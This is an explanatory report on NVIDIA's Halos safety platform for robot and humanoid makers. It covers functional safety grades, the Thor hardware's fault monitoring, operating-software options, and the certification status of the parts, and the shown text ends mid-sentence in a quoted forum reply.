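# NVIDIA's safety platform for robot and humanoid makers

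## What NVIDIA supplies to robot makers and why humanoids are hard to make safe

NVIDIA is an American company best known for the processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). It also sells computers, AI models and simulation software to firms that build robots, including humanoids. A humanoid is a general-purpose robot shaped roughly like a person, with a torso, two arms, and either legs or a wheeled base. On 22 June 2026 NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics, a safety platform for these firms that combines hardware, software and an inspection laboratory. It extends a system NVIDIA had built for self-driving cars.

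NVIDIA has many potential customers. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), written for a study group of the IEEE, an engineers' association, counted more than 160 humanoid models under development at over 120 companies. Each company has to build a machine that can move about and handle objects, and then give customers and regulators a reason to believe that it will not injure anyone.

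### What a developer can take from NVIDIA

A humanoid carries its own computer, and NVIDIA sells two suited to this use, Jetson Thor and IGX Thor. Both use the Thor chip, which is also in DRIVE AGX, NVIDIA's computer for cars. Jetson Thor is the general robot computer, which NVIDIA markets to humanoid developers. IGX Thor is the industrial one, and NVIDIA sells it with support for safety functions, including a separate group of processors on the chip that monitors the rest. The product menu on NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Safety* (2025) lists the Jetson line for "autonomous machines and embedded applications" and the IGX line for "functional safety and security". NVIDIA's technical article *Inside NVIDIA Halos for Robotics* lists IGX Thor with 14 processor cores, 128 GB of memory and up to 2,070 trillion low-precision calculations per second. NVIDIA argues that this is enough to run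 a robot's AI and its safety monitoring on one machine.

The AI model is GR00T, a family of openly downloadable vision-language-action models for controlling humanoids and other robots. These models turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction ("put the box on the shelf") into robot movements. They learn the movements from examples instead of following hand-written rules, and a developer can train them further on data from a particular robot. A different network often handles balance. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff* (2026) describes "whole-body controllers", neural networks that learn to turn sensor feedback into motion through many simulated trials. The roboticist Scott Kuindersma told the magazine that one such learned policy handles coordination, collision avoidance and balance together.

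The remaining product line is simulation. Isaac Sim simulates a robot moving through a building, using approximate physics. Within Halos, developers use it to generate artificial camera footage, which they feed to the real safety computer so they can stage a near miss without endangering anyone. Cosmos is a family of "world foundation models", which generate plausible scenes of the physical world. NVIDIA uses Cosmos alongside its other simulation tools to train and test driving software, and also offers it to robot developers.

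These products come separately. A firm can download GR00T and run it on Jetson Thor without buying any Halos-branded product. The launch statement, NVIDIA (2026), includes IGX Thor, a sensor link, the Halos operating software, a design for camera-based safety and the inspection lab in its list of parts of Halos for Robotics. Neither Jetson Thor nor GR00T is on the list.

### Functional safety and its grades

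Some of a machine's safety is passive. A rounded edge or a padded cover protects people whether or not the electronics work. Functional safety is the part that depends on a control system detecting a danger or fault and responding correctly. Engineers divide it into safety functions. Prather and Keller define a safety function as one that detects a particular hazard, either inside the machine (a fault) or outside it (an obstacle), and acts to avoid the harm or reduce it to an acceptable level. The condition the machine must then enter, such as stopped or slowed, is its safe state.

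A typical safety function on a factory arm has a laser scanner that detects a person crossing a line on the floor, a controller that registers the signal, and a circuit that cuts the motors and lets the brakes close. The function depends on all three parts, so even a very reliable controller does little to protect a worker the scanner misses.

Two standards grade how reliably such a function must work. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, has four safety integrity levels (SIL 1 to 4). ISO 13849, the standard for machinery, has five performance levels (PL a to e). Both scales are based on the probability of a dangerous failure per hour, so engineers can compare them. The table converts each level's probability range into average running time between dangerous failures, for functions that operate continuously or often.

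| Performance level (ISO 13849) | Safety integrity level (IEC 61508) | Average hours between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | none | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| b | 1 | 100,000 to about 330,000 |
| c | 1 | about 330,000 to 1 million |
| d | 2 | 1 million to 10 million |
| e | 3 | 10 million to 100 million |
| none | 4 | 100 million to 1 billion |

Prather and Keller note that for industrial robots, the functions that guard against the gravest risks typically have to reach PL d, or SIL 2 with enough duplication that one component can fail without disabling the function. At the weak end of PL d, a robot would lose such a function about once every million hours, or 114 years of continuous running. A fleet of a thousand robots working 20 hours a day reaches a million hours in 50 days, so one of them would lose the function about every seven weeks. The loss can lead to injury only if the danger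 the function guards against arises before someone notices.

This arithmetic suits parts that wear out or break at random. A design mistake, however, is in every copy of the product and takes effect whenever the triggering conditions recur. The standards therefore pair each numerical band with requirements for how engineers specify, write, review and test the system.

### Faults, misperceptions and harmful actions

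A humanoid can hurt someone when a part fails, such as when a memory cell flips, a cable breaks, or a joint sensor freezes at its last reading. Functional safety developed to handle hardware faults like these, and its remedies are well understood. Designers duplicate the part, and the system compares the copies' outputs and goes to the safe state if they differ.

A robot's perception can be wrong even when every component works as its maker intended, so there may be no broken part to find. NVIDIA gives the example of autonomous forklifts, whose onboard sensors can mistake cargo and trailer walls for obstacles, causing the truck to crawl or halt for no reason. The opposite error, mistaking a crouching worker for cargo, could kill someone. Perception errors also cluster, because when the lights dim or steam drifts across a camera, the images may no longer resemble those used to train the model,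 and its accuracy, in NVIDIA's words, "can no longer be assured". A failure rate per hour describes these errors poorly, since the rate depends on the warehouse, the season and the lighting as much as on the robot.

A robot can also cause harm by an action it executes correctly. Suppose someone nudges a humanoid carrying a crate. Its sensors register the push, its controller computes a good recovery, its motors carry it out, and the robot steps back onto a worker's foot. Prather and Keller warn that recoiling or throwing out a limb for balance may keep the robot upright but create another hazard. Similarly, a robot told to clear a table could lift a hot pan over a seated person without making any error in sensing or movement.

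Carmakers already address some of this with ISO 21448, a standard that covers harm from a system that works as designed but whose design is inadequate for the situation. Engineers apply it together with ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions. Prather and Keller found that such analysis is uncommon in robotics and concluded that humanoids need it. The distinction matters when judging any supplier, because a computer that catches nearly all of its own hardware faults may still not prevent harm from the hot pan.

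### Why a humanoid cannot simply stop

The last resort for making a fixed robot arm safe is also the simplest: cut power to its motors. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, while a category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt first. On a typical factory arm, brakes close when the current stops, so the arm holds its position even if every computer in it has failed. A fence keeps people out of reach.

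Cutting power to a walking robot's motors may make it topple. Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of the safety-equipment firm FORT Robotics, argues in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that this can be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop, because the robot can no longer catch itself or lower itself gently. FORT is developing products with Halos software, so Bivans has a commercial interest. But Prather and Keller reach the same conclusion, and add that one must assume a humanoid's locked pose is unstable even with every joint braked.

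Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how a safety controller created a new way for a robot to hurt someone. Agility's humanoid, Digit, at one stage used a controller outside the robot, and Digit fell when communication between the two failed. Agility then moved a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, but still kept its deployed robots behind physical barriers.

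The problem is serious because these machines are heavy. The average humanoid in Prather and Keller's survey weighed 66 kg and stood 163 cm tall, and models for heavy work are larger. Agility's fifth-generation Digit weighs 129 kg, stands 1.81 m tall and can carry 22.7 kg, according to 凤凰网's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026), a Chinese news report on its September release. If its centre of mass is at about half its height, a fall to the floor releases roughly 1,100 joules, as much as a 20 kg sack dropped from nearly six metres. The same calculation gives about 530 joules for the average humanoid.

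Large robots are more dangerous when they fall than the small ones seen tumbling harmlessly in videos. In the essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner, explains that doubling a robot's every length multiplies its mass by eight, along with the energy its motors must supply for comparable motions. Brooks's figure leaves out that the taller robot also falls twice as far, so the energy gravity releases in a fall rises about sixteenfold. He adds that a stumbling robot pumps energy into its legs to recover, and if it falls anyway, the legs swing fast with nothing to push against. He advises staying at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. Brooks is a known sceptic about humanoids, but the scaling argument does not depend on his scepticism.

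A robot arm reaches its safe state when its power is cut, but a humanoid has to finish its step, widen its stance and perhaps kneel before it switches off. This requires working motors, sensors, power and software, any of which may have just failed. The need for a controlled stop considerably raises the demands on the onboard computer. It also leaves the grading scheme without a good measure, because the robot's chance of recovering depends on its pose and the condition of the floor as well as on component failures. Prather and Keller reported in September 2025 that no test methods existed for validating a safety function that maintains balance. ISO 25785-1, a standard for self-balancing industrial robots, has reached the committee draft stage.

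### Why limiting force limits the work

Another established safety measure is to make the robot too weak to do damage. Collaborative robots, the light arms that share benches with factory workers, are designed to avoid contact and to limit their force in case it happens.

Humanoids are meant to do heavy work. To hold up a 22.7 kg load, Agility's Digit has to push upwards with about 223 newtons. ISO/TS 15066, the specification that set contact limits for collaborative robots, allowed 140 newtons for a sustained press against a person's chest. A robot limited to that force across both arms could lift no more than about 14 kg. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, said in an interview that a robot so weak that it can only bump people gently is also too weak to do useful work (reported in Chinese by 杨 in *英伟达发布Halos软件，加速人形机器人商业化安全认证*).

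A humanoid also cannot follow the rule that keeps warehouse vehicles safe, which is to stop before touching anything. Melonee Wise, then at Agility, said in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* that a humanoid's value lies in going out and touching things. Stopping whenever a person comes near reduces productivity, as Quartz noted in its account of the Halos launch, and rules out jobs such as passing a tool to a colleague or sharing a load.

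A strong robot working among people has to apply 200 newtons to a crate and almost none to the person beside it. Its control system must reliably tell the two apart within a fraction of a second, which makes perception part of the safety function. Learned models are the best available tool for recognising people in a cluttered room, but they are also the component that is hardest to assess under the older standards. NVIDIA proposes to fill this gap by putting the AI and the equipment that monitors it on the same computer.

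### From cars to robots

NVIDIA announced Halos in March 2025 as a safety system for autonomous vehicles. As NVIDIA described it then, Halos included chips, the DriveOS operating system, tools for curating training data, simulation, and a lab that inspected the integration of carmakers' and suppliers' products. Much of this already existed and was now grouped under one name. The robot version followed fifteen months later at Automate, an industrial automation show in Chicago, and Agility was the first company to adopt parts of it.

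The case for trusting NVIDIA's robot safety platform relies heavily on the company's earlier work on autonomous vehicles. NVIDIA cites more than 18,600 engineering years of safety development for those vehicles and, in the technical article, over 7 million lines of safety-assessed code. It argues that robotics can use this work because the two fields share development processes, tools and foundational standards.

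The counts do show a large and lasting commitment of staff. In March 2025 NVIDIA put the total at more than 15,000 engineering years, so the increase by June 2026 corresponds to nearly 3,000 people working full time, if both round numbers are close to the truth. Few humanoid start-ups could assign even a hundredth as many people to safety. Somebody has also compared the assessed code with a set of requirements, which many young firms can't say of their own software.

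These figures measure effort, which has an uncertain relation to results. An NVIDIA (2025) product brief from May of that year already listed 7 million lines of assessed code, along with 15,000 engineering years. The published total of engineering years has since risen by 3,600, but the line count has not changed. Rounding may explain that, or the engineers may have spent the time testing and revising. The figures don't show how many defects remain, how often the system misses a person, or which of the 7 million lines run on a robot. A higher line count would not necessarily be better, because every added line of safety software also has to be correct.

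How much of NVIDIA's automotive safety work carries over to humanoids depends on the danger. A corrupted memory cell is the same fault in a car and a humanoid, so NVIDIA has a strong claim that its years of work apply there. Perception transfers in part, because recognising a worker at arm's length is similar to recognising pedestrians from a moving car, but the distances, postures and obstructions differ. Automotive experience is of little help with actions that go as planned and still do harm. A car avoids contact with people and can usually brake to a halt without falling over, whereas a humanoid handles objects next to people and has to keep its balance while it stops.

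NVIDIA wants to do more than sell components. Its technical article describes an industry ready to replace "ad hoc safety implementations" with a shared foundation, and declares that "Halos is that foundation." Liang (2026), in *Halos signals Nvidia's bid to make safety certification the robotics gateway*, interprets the launch as an attempt to control how robots reach the market. NVIDIA has an opening because robot makers can start out with little safety practice of their own. Agility Robotics admits that safety was far from a priority in its research days and that its third-generation Digit had only a remote emergency stop. Agility has since built up safety teams and its own safety system, into which it is now fitting NVIDIA's parts. A firm still at the earlier stage could buy the same computer and software without having anyone on staff who can work out what happens when the robot falls.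 It is unclear whether a supplier's platform can become the safety practice of firms that have none of their own.

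## What the engineering documents show about the hardware and operating software

A firm without safety staff would depend on NVIDIA's computer to detect its own faults and report them in time. NVIDIA's public documents explain fairly well how IGX Thor should do this. An application note covers its use in safety systems more fully, but NVIDIA releases it only under a non-disclosure agreement. Several of the public descriptions concern Orin, the chip before Thor, though NVIDIA has kept the same basic arrangement in Thor.

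A humanoid might slow down whenever its cameras show a person within three metres. A neural network on the main processors detects people using weights stored in the computer's memory, where a stray particle could flip a bit.

### From a flipped bit to a stopped motor

IGX Thor uses error-correcting memory, which stores check bits alongside the data. A common version adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data. When a processor reads the data, the hardware recomputes the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. If one bit has flipped, the mismatches show which one, and the hardware corrects it before the neural network receives the data. If two bits in the same group have flipped, the hardware can detect the error but not locate it, so it can only report the error.

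Other monitors track the chip's temperature, voltages and clocks. NVIDIA's technical article reports more than 22,000 safety mechanisms, but that count is hard to interpret without knowing what share of dangerous faults they catch. A failure analysis would provide that share. NVIDIA's June 2026 safety brief lists this analysis among the platform's supporting documents but doesn't give the result.

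NVIDIA's *Safety Framework and Error Reporting* describes how Orin passes on the alarm. The monitor signals a circuit, the Hardware Safety Manager, which interrupts a processor in the functional safety island, the separate group of processors that watches the rest of the chip. Software on the island then notifies a microcontroller outside the chip by sending a message over a data link and changing the voltage on a dedicated error pin. According to NVIDIA's *Functional Safety Island (FSI)*, the manager circuit also drives that pin, which would warn the microcontroller even if the island's software had hung. Because a processor that has stopped working cannot send an alarm, the Thor version adds a heartbeat, a regular signal whose absence counts as an alarm.

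The island has to be more reliable than the processors it monitors. On Orin it contains four lockstep processors. Each is a pair of cores that execute the same instructions while a circuit compares their outputs. If a particle disrupts one core, the outputs differ and the circuit flags a fault almost immediately. The comparison does not show which core is right, so the processor has to report the fault and stop relying on the result. Lockstep does not catch programming mistakes, because both cores execute the same faulty instructions. For Thor, NVIDIA describes the island as a redundant set of processors with their own memory, power rail and clocks. They can execute up to 12 billion instructions per second on a standard benchmark, compared with about 10 billion on Orin.

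The Safety Extension Package, now part of Halos Core, collects these errors and passes them on. It contains drivers for the hardware tests, sample firmware for the island and the microcontroller, and a library that lets ordinary programs report their own errors. NVIDIA's *Safety Features* includes a demonstration for IGX Orin, the previous industrial computer. A developer starts a small program on the main processors and types in an error code, which then appears on the microcontroller's console. This confirms that a message can cross the board, but the developer still has to decide what the robot does in response. NVIDIA's *Safety Extension Package (SEP) Developer Guide* accordingly describes the package as a framework to support safety functions.

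The microcontroller sits on the carrier board, the circuit board that the computing module plugs into. Because it is a separate chip, it can still act if Thor overheats or locks up completely. NVIDIA's product page describes the IGX T5000 as a module of 100 by 87 mm and the T7000 as a complete board of about 244 by 199 mm. The T5000 is the more obvious choice for a humanoid's torso, but according to an NVIDIA article introducing the range, it has only the island, while the T7000 also has the safety microcontroller. A humanoid maker that buys the T5000 must therefore add the microcontroller or find a board supplier that does. Jetson Thor comes without this safety support.

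After detecting a hazard, the platform must still get a stop command to the machine's motors. NVIDIA's *Safety MCU*, written for IGX Orin, gives the example of a conveyor belt run by an industrial controller. IGX monitors the area through cameras and, if it detects a potential violation, tells the controller to stop the belt using a safety protocol such as PROFIsafe. On Thor, software called Edge Safety Link provides the interface to safety-related sensors and actuators. NVIDIA describes it as infrastructure on which developers can implement PROFIsafe and two similar protocols, so a robot maker must still implement the protocol or buy an implementation from a supplier such as Acontis.

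Safety protocols of this type number each message, attach a checksum and set a deadline. A motor drive that receives no valid message before the deadline automatically goes to its safe state. On a conveyor, this makes even a cut cable harmless. If every joint drive in a humanoid responded to a cut cable by removing torque, the robot would collapse. The maker therefore has to specify what each joint does when messages stop, because this cannot be determined from the protocol.

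NVIDIA's *IGX-SW 2.0 Production Release*, whose boot firmware dates from March 2026, also has a gap near the start of this chain. It corrects single-bit memory errors by default, but the island's feature for handling double-bit errors, which takes the faulty region of memory out of use, "does not work". NVIDIA promises it for a later release. A buyer who read only the specification would see error-correcting memory but not this limitation. The release notes cover IGX OS, NVIDIA's general operating software for the computer, and the separate early-access version of Halos Core may behave differently.

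### Faults that hide and faults that spread

A fault in a monitor can have no visible effect for months, and engineers call this a latent fault. For example, the circuit that compares two lockstep cores might get stuck signaling that they agree. The robot would work normally, but if one of the cores then failed, no alarm would sound. IGX Thor uses an in-system test to find latent faults. The test feeds known patterns through the chip's logic and memory and checks the results.

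Such tests disturb whatever the circuits are doing, so designers usually run them when a machine starts up or shuts down. A robot that works two eight-hour shifts without a restart could run for 16 hours with a broken monitor. The maker has to schedule restarts often enough to meet the failure rate it claims.

Freedom from interference means that a less important program cannot corrupt, delay or starve a more important one. NVIDIA's case for IGX Thor depends on this because the product runs AI and safety monitoring on the same machine. The chip restricts each program to its own region of memory, places firewalls on the internal network between processors, and uses a watchdog to catch graphics jobs that run too long. These measures address software faults. A power surge or an overheated package could disable a function and its monitor together, so the island has separate power and clocks,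 and the microcontroller is on another part of the board.

The island shares a chip with the main processors, so the safety brief's phrase "maximally independent" is more accurate than "physically isolated", the phrase in NVIDIA's technical article. On Orin, the island also has no permanent storage, and the main chip's start-up software loads the island's programs. This dependence is acceptable if the robot cannot move until the island signals that it is running.

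Isolation is less complete on the graphics processor, which runs the neural networks. In its article introducing the range, NVIDIA promotes dividing this processor into "fully isolated instances" so that other tasks don't slow safety-critical work. The production release does not support this feature on built-in or added graphics processors. According to the release notes, the built-in graphics processor on one developer kit may become unavailable after 12 or more hours of heavy load, until someone restarts the system. An oversized memory request may also reboot the whole device.

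Bugs like these are common in new computing platforms, and an independent monitor exists partly to deal with them. But the monitor cannot take over the graphics processor's work. If the person detector stops working, the island can report that the robot is no longer able to locate people. The robot then has to reach a stable posture without the failed processor, and without its balance controller if that ran on the same processor.

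### Linux alone, or Linux beside QNX

NVIDIA offers Halos Core in two configurations, both in early access. In the simpler one, Linux runs on the main processors, and small real-time operating systems run on the island and the microcontroller. Linux suits AI work because nearly all AI tools already run on it. But it is very large, and a defect in one driver can crash the whole system. A developer who chooses this version would want to keep the critical safety logic small enough to run on the island or the microcontroller. For example, the island can run the decision logic of NVIDIA's camera-based safety design.

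The other configuration adds QNX, a commercial real-time operating system used in cars and medical devices. A hypervisor, software that divides one computer into several virtual ones, gives Linux and QNX separate shares of the main processors and memory. If Linux crashes, QNX should keep running. QNX's *Simplifying Safety in Robotics* explains that the core of its system contains only the most essential functions, while drivers, file systems and networking run as separate programs, so a failed driver does not crash the rest of the system.

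The QNX partition may give a humanoid's safety software more room. A program that plans a controlled crouch after a fault could be too big for the island, but in the partition it can use the much faster main processors while staying separate from Linux. The developer must license QNX, get NVIDIA's approval for the application, and maintain a second operating system. Linux and the QNX partition also both depend on the hypervisor. QNX acknowledges that the separation between safe and other work "is managed in software", so a serious hypervisor defect could undo it.

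In either configuration, the neural networks run under Linux. QNX can check that their results arrive on time and look plausible, and can slow the robot if they don't. QNX's certificate does not cover whether the networks have detected a person.

### Checking the data on its way in

Holoscan Sensor Bridge connects cameras, other sensors and actuators to IGX Thor over Ethernet. It can place images directly in the graphics processor's memory, which is faster than copying them through the main processors. More important for safety, it has a protocol that checks data from one end of the connection to the other. NVIDIA grades this protocol at SIL 2.

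If a camera freezes, its last image may be sharp and contain no people, so the neural network will correctly find no one in it even if someone has since walked in front of the robot. The receiving end can detect from the message numbers and times that images have stopped arriving or that old ones are arriving again. Because the receiver can detect lost or altered data, engineers don't have to prove that every cable and switch in between is reliable.

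The protocol would not help if the image sensor itself repeated a picture and the electronics gave it a new number. Halos Core includes watermarking and camera testing services, which presumably address such faults. Encryption and device authentication guard against someone substituting a false camera feed. Images affected by a dirty lens or strong glare would pass all these checks, because the data would arrive exactly as the camera recorded it. NVIDIA's production release notes also list unresolved stream errors with one Sensor Bridge camera on a developer kit.

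### What the SIL figures count

In its safety brief, NVIDIA makes separate claims about design mistakes, which engineers call systematic failures, and about parts that break. An hourly failure rate is a poor measure of systematic failures, so the standards set grades for the firm's development process instead. NVIDIA describes its hardware and software processes as compliant with the car standard ISO 26262 up to ASIL D, its highest grade, and "compatible" with IEC 61508 up to SIL 3.

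NVIDIA uses "compatible", a weaker term than "compliant", only for the standard that matters most to robots. The claim is plausible because the two standards share much of their method, but a robot maker needs an assessor to agree with it.

The brief's software claim has also become broader. In the February 2026 version, NVIDIA made the claim for the Safety Extension Package. In June it made the same claim, naming the same process, for all of Halos Core, which includes Linux. Outside programmers wrote most of Linux without following NVIDIA's process, so the February claim is easier to accept. NVIDIA was cautious about this in its car business in May 2025, when it listed a safety version of Linux for vehicles as a "future offering".

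NVIDIA claims a lower level of safety for random hardware failures, such as the flipped bit. It states that the Thor chip meets the requirements of ASIL B, the second-lowest of the four car grades, and is compatible up to SIL 2, with SIL 3 for the island. A small island is much easier to cover thoroughly than an entire AI processor. Where a single fault could otherwise cause danger, the ISO 26262 target is for the design to detect or make harmless 90% of faults at ASIL B and 99% at ASIL D.

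Stated as the probability of a dangerous failure per hour, SIL 2 covers the range from 10⁻⁷ up to 10⁻⁶, and SIL 3 covers 10⁻⁸ up to 10⁻⁷. Imagine a fleet of 10,000 robots, each running 4,000 hours a year:

10,000 × 4,000 = 40 million robot-hours a year

SIL 2 upper limit: 40 million × 10⁻⁶ = 40 dangerous failures a year

SIL 3 upper limit: 40 million × 10⁻⁷ = 4 dangerous failures a year

At the better end of each range, the figures would be 4 and 0.4. Most such failures would injure nobody. The limits apply to each safety function separately, so if each robot has one function for slowing near people and another for limiting arm speed, the fleet could have up to 80 such failures a year and still meet SIL 2 on both.

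Each allowance also has to cover the whole function, from camera to motor drive. If the Thor chip used the whole SIL 2 allowance, nothing would remain for the camera, the connection or the drives. An SIL 3 island does not raise the level of a function whose other parts reach only SIL 2. A chip "compatible up to SIL 2" can contribute to an SIL 2 robot function, but the brief does not give the failure rates needed to tell whether the function reaches that level.

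These figures exclude cases where the neural network fails to recognise a person, which the chip's monitors would not report. Suppose each robot in the fleet comes near someone ten times an hour, making 400 million encounters a year. A hypothetical detector that missed one person in a million would miss 400 a year, ten times the SIL 2 limit for hardware failures. To reduce that to 40, it would have to miss no more than one person in ten million.

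NVIDIA's hardware lets developers run a task on two different processors, such as the graphics processor and a main processor, and compare the results. Engineers can use such pairs to build a function with a higher safety grade than its parts. This works well for detecting hardware faults. But if both processors run the same network on the same image, they will make the same mistakes, such as missing a crouching worker. A different type of sensor could catch some of these errors if it doesn't fail under the same conditions.

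### What outside assessors have confirmed

TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland are German companies that test, inspect and certify industrial products. An inspection checks an item against stated requirements, while a certificate is a certifier's formal statement that a product meets a standard. NVIDIA's publicity makes the two easy to confuse. According to the launch statement, NVIDIA (2026), TÜV Rheinland "is inspecting" IGX Thor, Halos OS and Sensor Bridge for "functional safety certification readiness". That work builds on TÜV SÜD's inspection of the Thor chip and Halos Core under the car standard.

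TÜV SÜD has fully certified an earlier NVIDIA product, the car operating software DriveOS 6.0, to ASIL D. NVIDIA had first announced that certificate as pending and by May 2025 listed it as complete, which gives some reason to expect the robot assessments to end the same way. Brown (2026), in *Certification Report NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1*, records a further certificate from February 2026, but it covers security and applies to the same older generation of software.

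| Part | Assessor | Standard or purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thor chip | TÜV SÜD | ISO 26262 | Inspected |
| Functional safety island | None named separately | ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 | "Designed to meet" |
| Halos Core | TÜV SÜD | ISO 26262 | Inspected |
| IGX Thor computer | TÜV Rheinland | Readiness for functional safety certification | Inspection under way in June 2026 |
| Halos OS, including Halos Core | TÜV Rheinland | Readiness for functional safety certification | Inspection under way in June 2026 |
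| Holoscan Sensor Bridge | TÜV Rheinland | Readiness for functional safety certification | Inspection under way in June 2026 |
| DriveOS 6.0 for cars | TÜV SÜD | ISO 26262, ASIL D | Certified |
| DRIVE OS virtualization software 6.0.9 | TrustCB | Common Criteria (security) | Certified |
| QNX OS for Safety 8.0 | Not named by QNX | IEC 61508 SIL 3, ISO 26262 ASIL D | Certified, according to QNX |

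NVIDIA makes stronger claims about the status of these parts in a technical article published for the same launch. There it calls Halos Core "certified to automotive safety standards" and says that assessments by both TÜV companies "confirm compliance" for cars and robots. In the launch statement, NVIDIA mentions only an inspection of Halos Core and describes TÜV Rheinland's work as unfinished. NVIDIA also introduces Halos Core in the article as the next generation of DriveOS, which may explain why it calls Halos Core certified.

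If so, the certificate belongs to the older software. NVIDIA's car software moved from Orin to Thor with DriveOS 7.0, and NVIDIA's *FSI and Safety Services Package (FSISSP) Changes* lists the accompanying changes to the island's software. NVIDIA merged two components into one, moved routine memory checking to the island, and for later releases required a new version of the compiler that turns the island's code into machine instructions. Any of these changes may be an improvement, but a safety certificate normally applies to particular versions, and an assessor would want to review the changes before extending it.

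NVIDIA's *What Are the Best Platforms for Robotics Companies* (2026), last updated in May, describes the safety island as "designed to meet" the car and industrial standards in its main text but as "certified to" them in its summary. The product page also uses "designed to meet". According to the article introducing the range, IGX Thor "complies with" both standards and "targets" SIL 2. NVIDIA's developer FAQ calls the IGX line "Functional Safety Certification Ready", which is closest to the launch statement.

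The timing of TÜV Rheinland's work is also unclear. NVIDIA's February brief listed a TÜV Rheinland inspection report among the available documents, but the launch statement four months later described an inspection as under way. There may have been an earlier report on the design and a later inspection of the product, but neither document explains this.

Some of the stronger wording also appears in other companies' material. GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Halos for Robotics to improve robot AI compute and safety* reproduces much of the launch text but refers to TÜV SÜD's "certification of Halos Core" where NVIDIA's version has "inspection". QNX's page describes its operating system "along with NVIDIA IGX Thor" as pre-certified up to SIL 3, although the FAQ further down links the certification evidence only to QNX OS for Safety 8.0. A start-up that relied on QNX's first statement could believe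 it had bought a certified computer.

No functional safety certificate for IGX Thor, Halos Core or Sensor Bridge appears to have been announced between the June launch and early December 2026. A buyer should ask for the certificate itself and check it, including the version number and standard, against the certifier's database. The "NVIDIA Certified" label on computers from NVIDIA's partners is no substitute, because that programme tests whether NVIDIA's AI software runs properly on them.

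### What the documents can prove about a finished robot

A chip supplier designs safety features without knowing which robot will use the chip. It has to assume how often the customer will run the self-tests, how quickly the robot must react and what will happen after an alarm, and it lists these assumptions in a safety manual. If the documents are accurate and the robot maker meets every assumption, the documents can show that the computer will detect and report most of its own hardware faults. They also save the maker from analysing a chip with billions of transistors, which no humanoid start-up could do alone.

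The maker still has to design the safety function around the chip. NVIDIA's June brief includes an example, "AI/ML Single-Channel Safety Function", in which a monitor and a decision engine supervise one path from sensors to actuators. On industrial robots, the functions that guard against the gravest risks usually have to keep working after one component fails, which a single path does not ensure. The February version showed arrangements with two inputs, two logic channels and two outputs. Choosing between such designs requires expertise that a young firm may not have.

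Timing also depends on the finished machine. QNX cites a perception result arriving 50 milliseconds late as an example of a safety problem. A robot hand moving at two metres per second travels 10 cm in that time. The total delay includes the time needed to detect the fault, alert the island and the microcontroller, send the command and slow the arm. NVIDIA controls the first few steps, but how long the arm takes to slow often depends on the motors and the weight of the load.

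A humanoid's maker has to cause faults on purpose to find out whether the robot reaches a safe state. Engineers can disconnect a camera, corrupt a block of memory or shut down the graphics processor while the robot is standing on one leg with a full crate. They then measure how long the robot takes to respond and whether it stays upright. NVIDIA's inspection lab has the narrower task of reviewing IGX customers' documentation against the requirements in NVIDIA's application note, according to ANAB's *Scope of Accreditation* (2025).

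## What NVIDIA tells developers who build on GR00T and Jetson Thor

NVIDIA supports safety functions on IGX Thor, but it markets Jetson Thor to humanoid developers. When Jetson Thor went on sale in August 2025, Maheshwari (2025) presented it in *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* as a computer built to run models like GR00T. Maheshwari listed four layers that a humanoid needs: an interface to the sensors and motors, real-time control, perception and planning, and high-level reasoning. The list mentions safety only as a reason to keep the control layer fast. A new company can follow this advice and get a robot to pick up boxes without learning about functional safety first.

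### One chip, two products

The Jetson T5000 and IGX T5000 modules have the same computing power, memory (128 GB) and pins, so a carrier board designed for one fits the other. NVIDIA calls the move from Jetson to IGX "seamless". The table combines recent prices with the product comparison from NVIDIA's website in December 2026.

| | Jetson Thor (T5000) | IGX Thor (T5000) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak AI performance | 2,070 trillion low-precision calculations per second | Same |
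| Functional safety island | Not listed as a feature | Supported |
| Safety microcontroller | Not listed as a feature | Supported, but the carrier board has to provide it |
| Module price, orders of 1,000 or more | $4,999 | $5,499 |
| Cheapest developer kit | $5,499 | $7,000, including the microcontroller |
| Software support | Up to 5 years, best effort, through forums | Up to 10 years under an optional paid contract |
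| Bug and security fixes | Quarterly, best effort | As needed |

The price gap between the Jetson and IGX modules is small. Notebookcheck reported in July 2026 that NVIDIA had raised the price of the Jetson T5000 from $2,999 to $4,999, and NVIDIA's *Jetson Thor Developer Kit* confirms the higher price for the kit. If the module price has not changed since, a large buyer pays $500, or 10%, more per robot for the IGX version. A firm building ten robots will not get either bulk price, but the module's price is unlikely to stop it from choosing IGX.

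The service terms may matter more over the life of a robot. If a firm finds a driver bug in its third year of sales that sometimes delays camera images, as a Jetson customer it can report the bug on a public forum, where NVIDIA promises its best effort but no response time. An IGX customer with the paid contract has a guaranteed level of service. IGX T5000 buyers who decline the contract also depend on a forum.

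NVIDIA is keeping this division in its next products. In July 2026 it announced the T3000, a module that is about half the size of the T5000 and uses about half the power. It described the IGX version as having the same performance "with integrated functional safety". The Jetson version is due in the first quarter of 2027.

### Whether Jetson developers can use the safety island

In the safety chapter of Jetson Thor's technical brief, *NVIDIA Jetson Thor Series*, Pathak (2025) describes the safety island, its watchdog timers and its direct connections to actuators. But the product named in the chapter is IGX Thor, and Pathak doesn't explain there whether Jetson customers can use any of these features. A hurried reader could easily assume they can, since every page has "Jetson Thor" at the top.

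Elsewhere in the brief, Pathak does credit Jetson Thor with one form of protection, the ability to divide its graphics processor, which NVIDIA also promotes for IGX Thor. Dividing the processor would not detect that a perception program had missed someone, and it could not stop the motors.

Answers on NVIDIA's developer forum give a better idea of what Jetson customers can do. In *Linux control path for FSI_CANx_STBY control on AGX Thor*, the developer conan7963 was designing a board for Jetson Thor. In NVIDIA's reference design, two of the island's pins appeared to control the chips for CAN, a type of wiring that carries messages between controllers and motors, but the spreadsheet for configuring pins offered no way to set them. The reply, apparently from NVIDIA staff, said that the island's CAN connections are on by default in the developer kit and that the two pins are hidden because "we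 don't expect customer using them".

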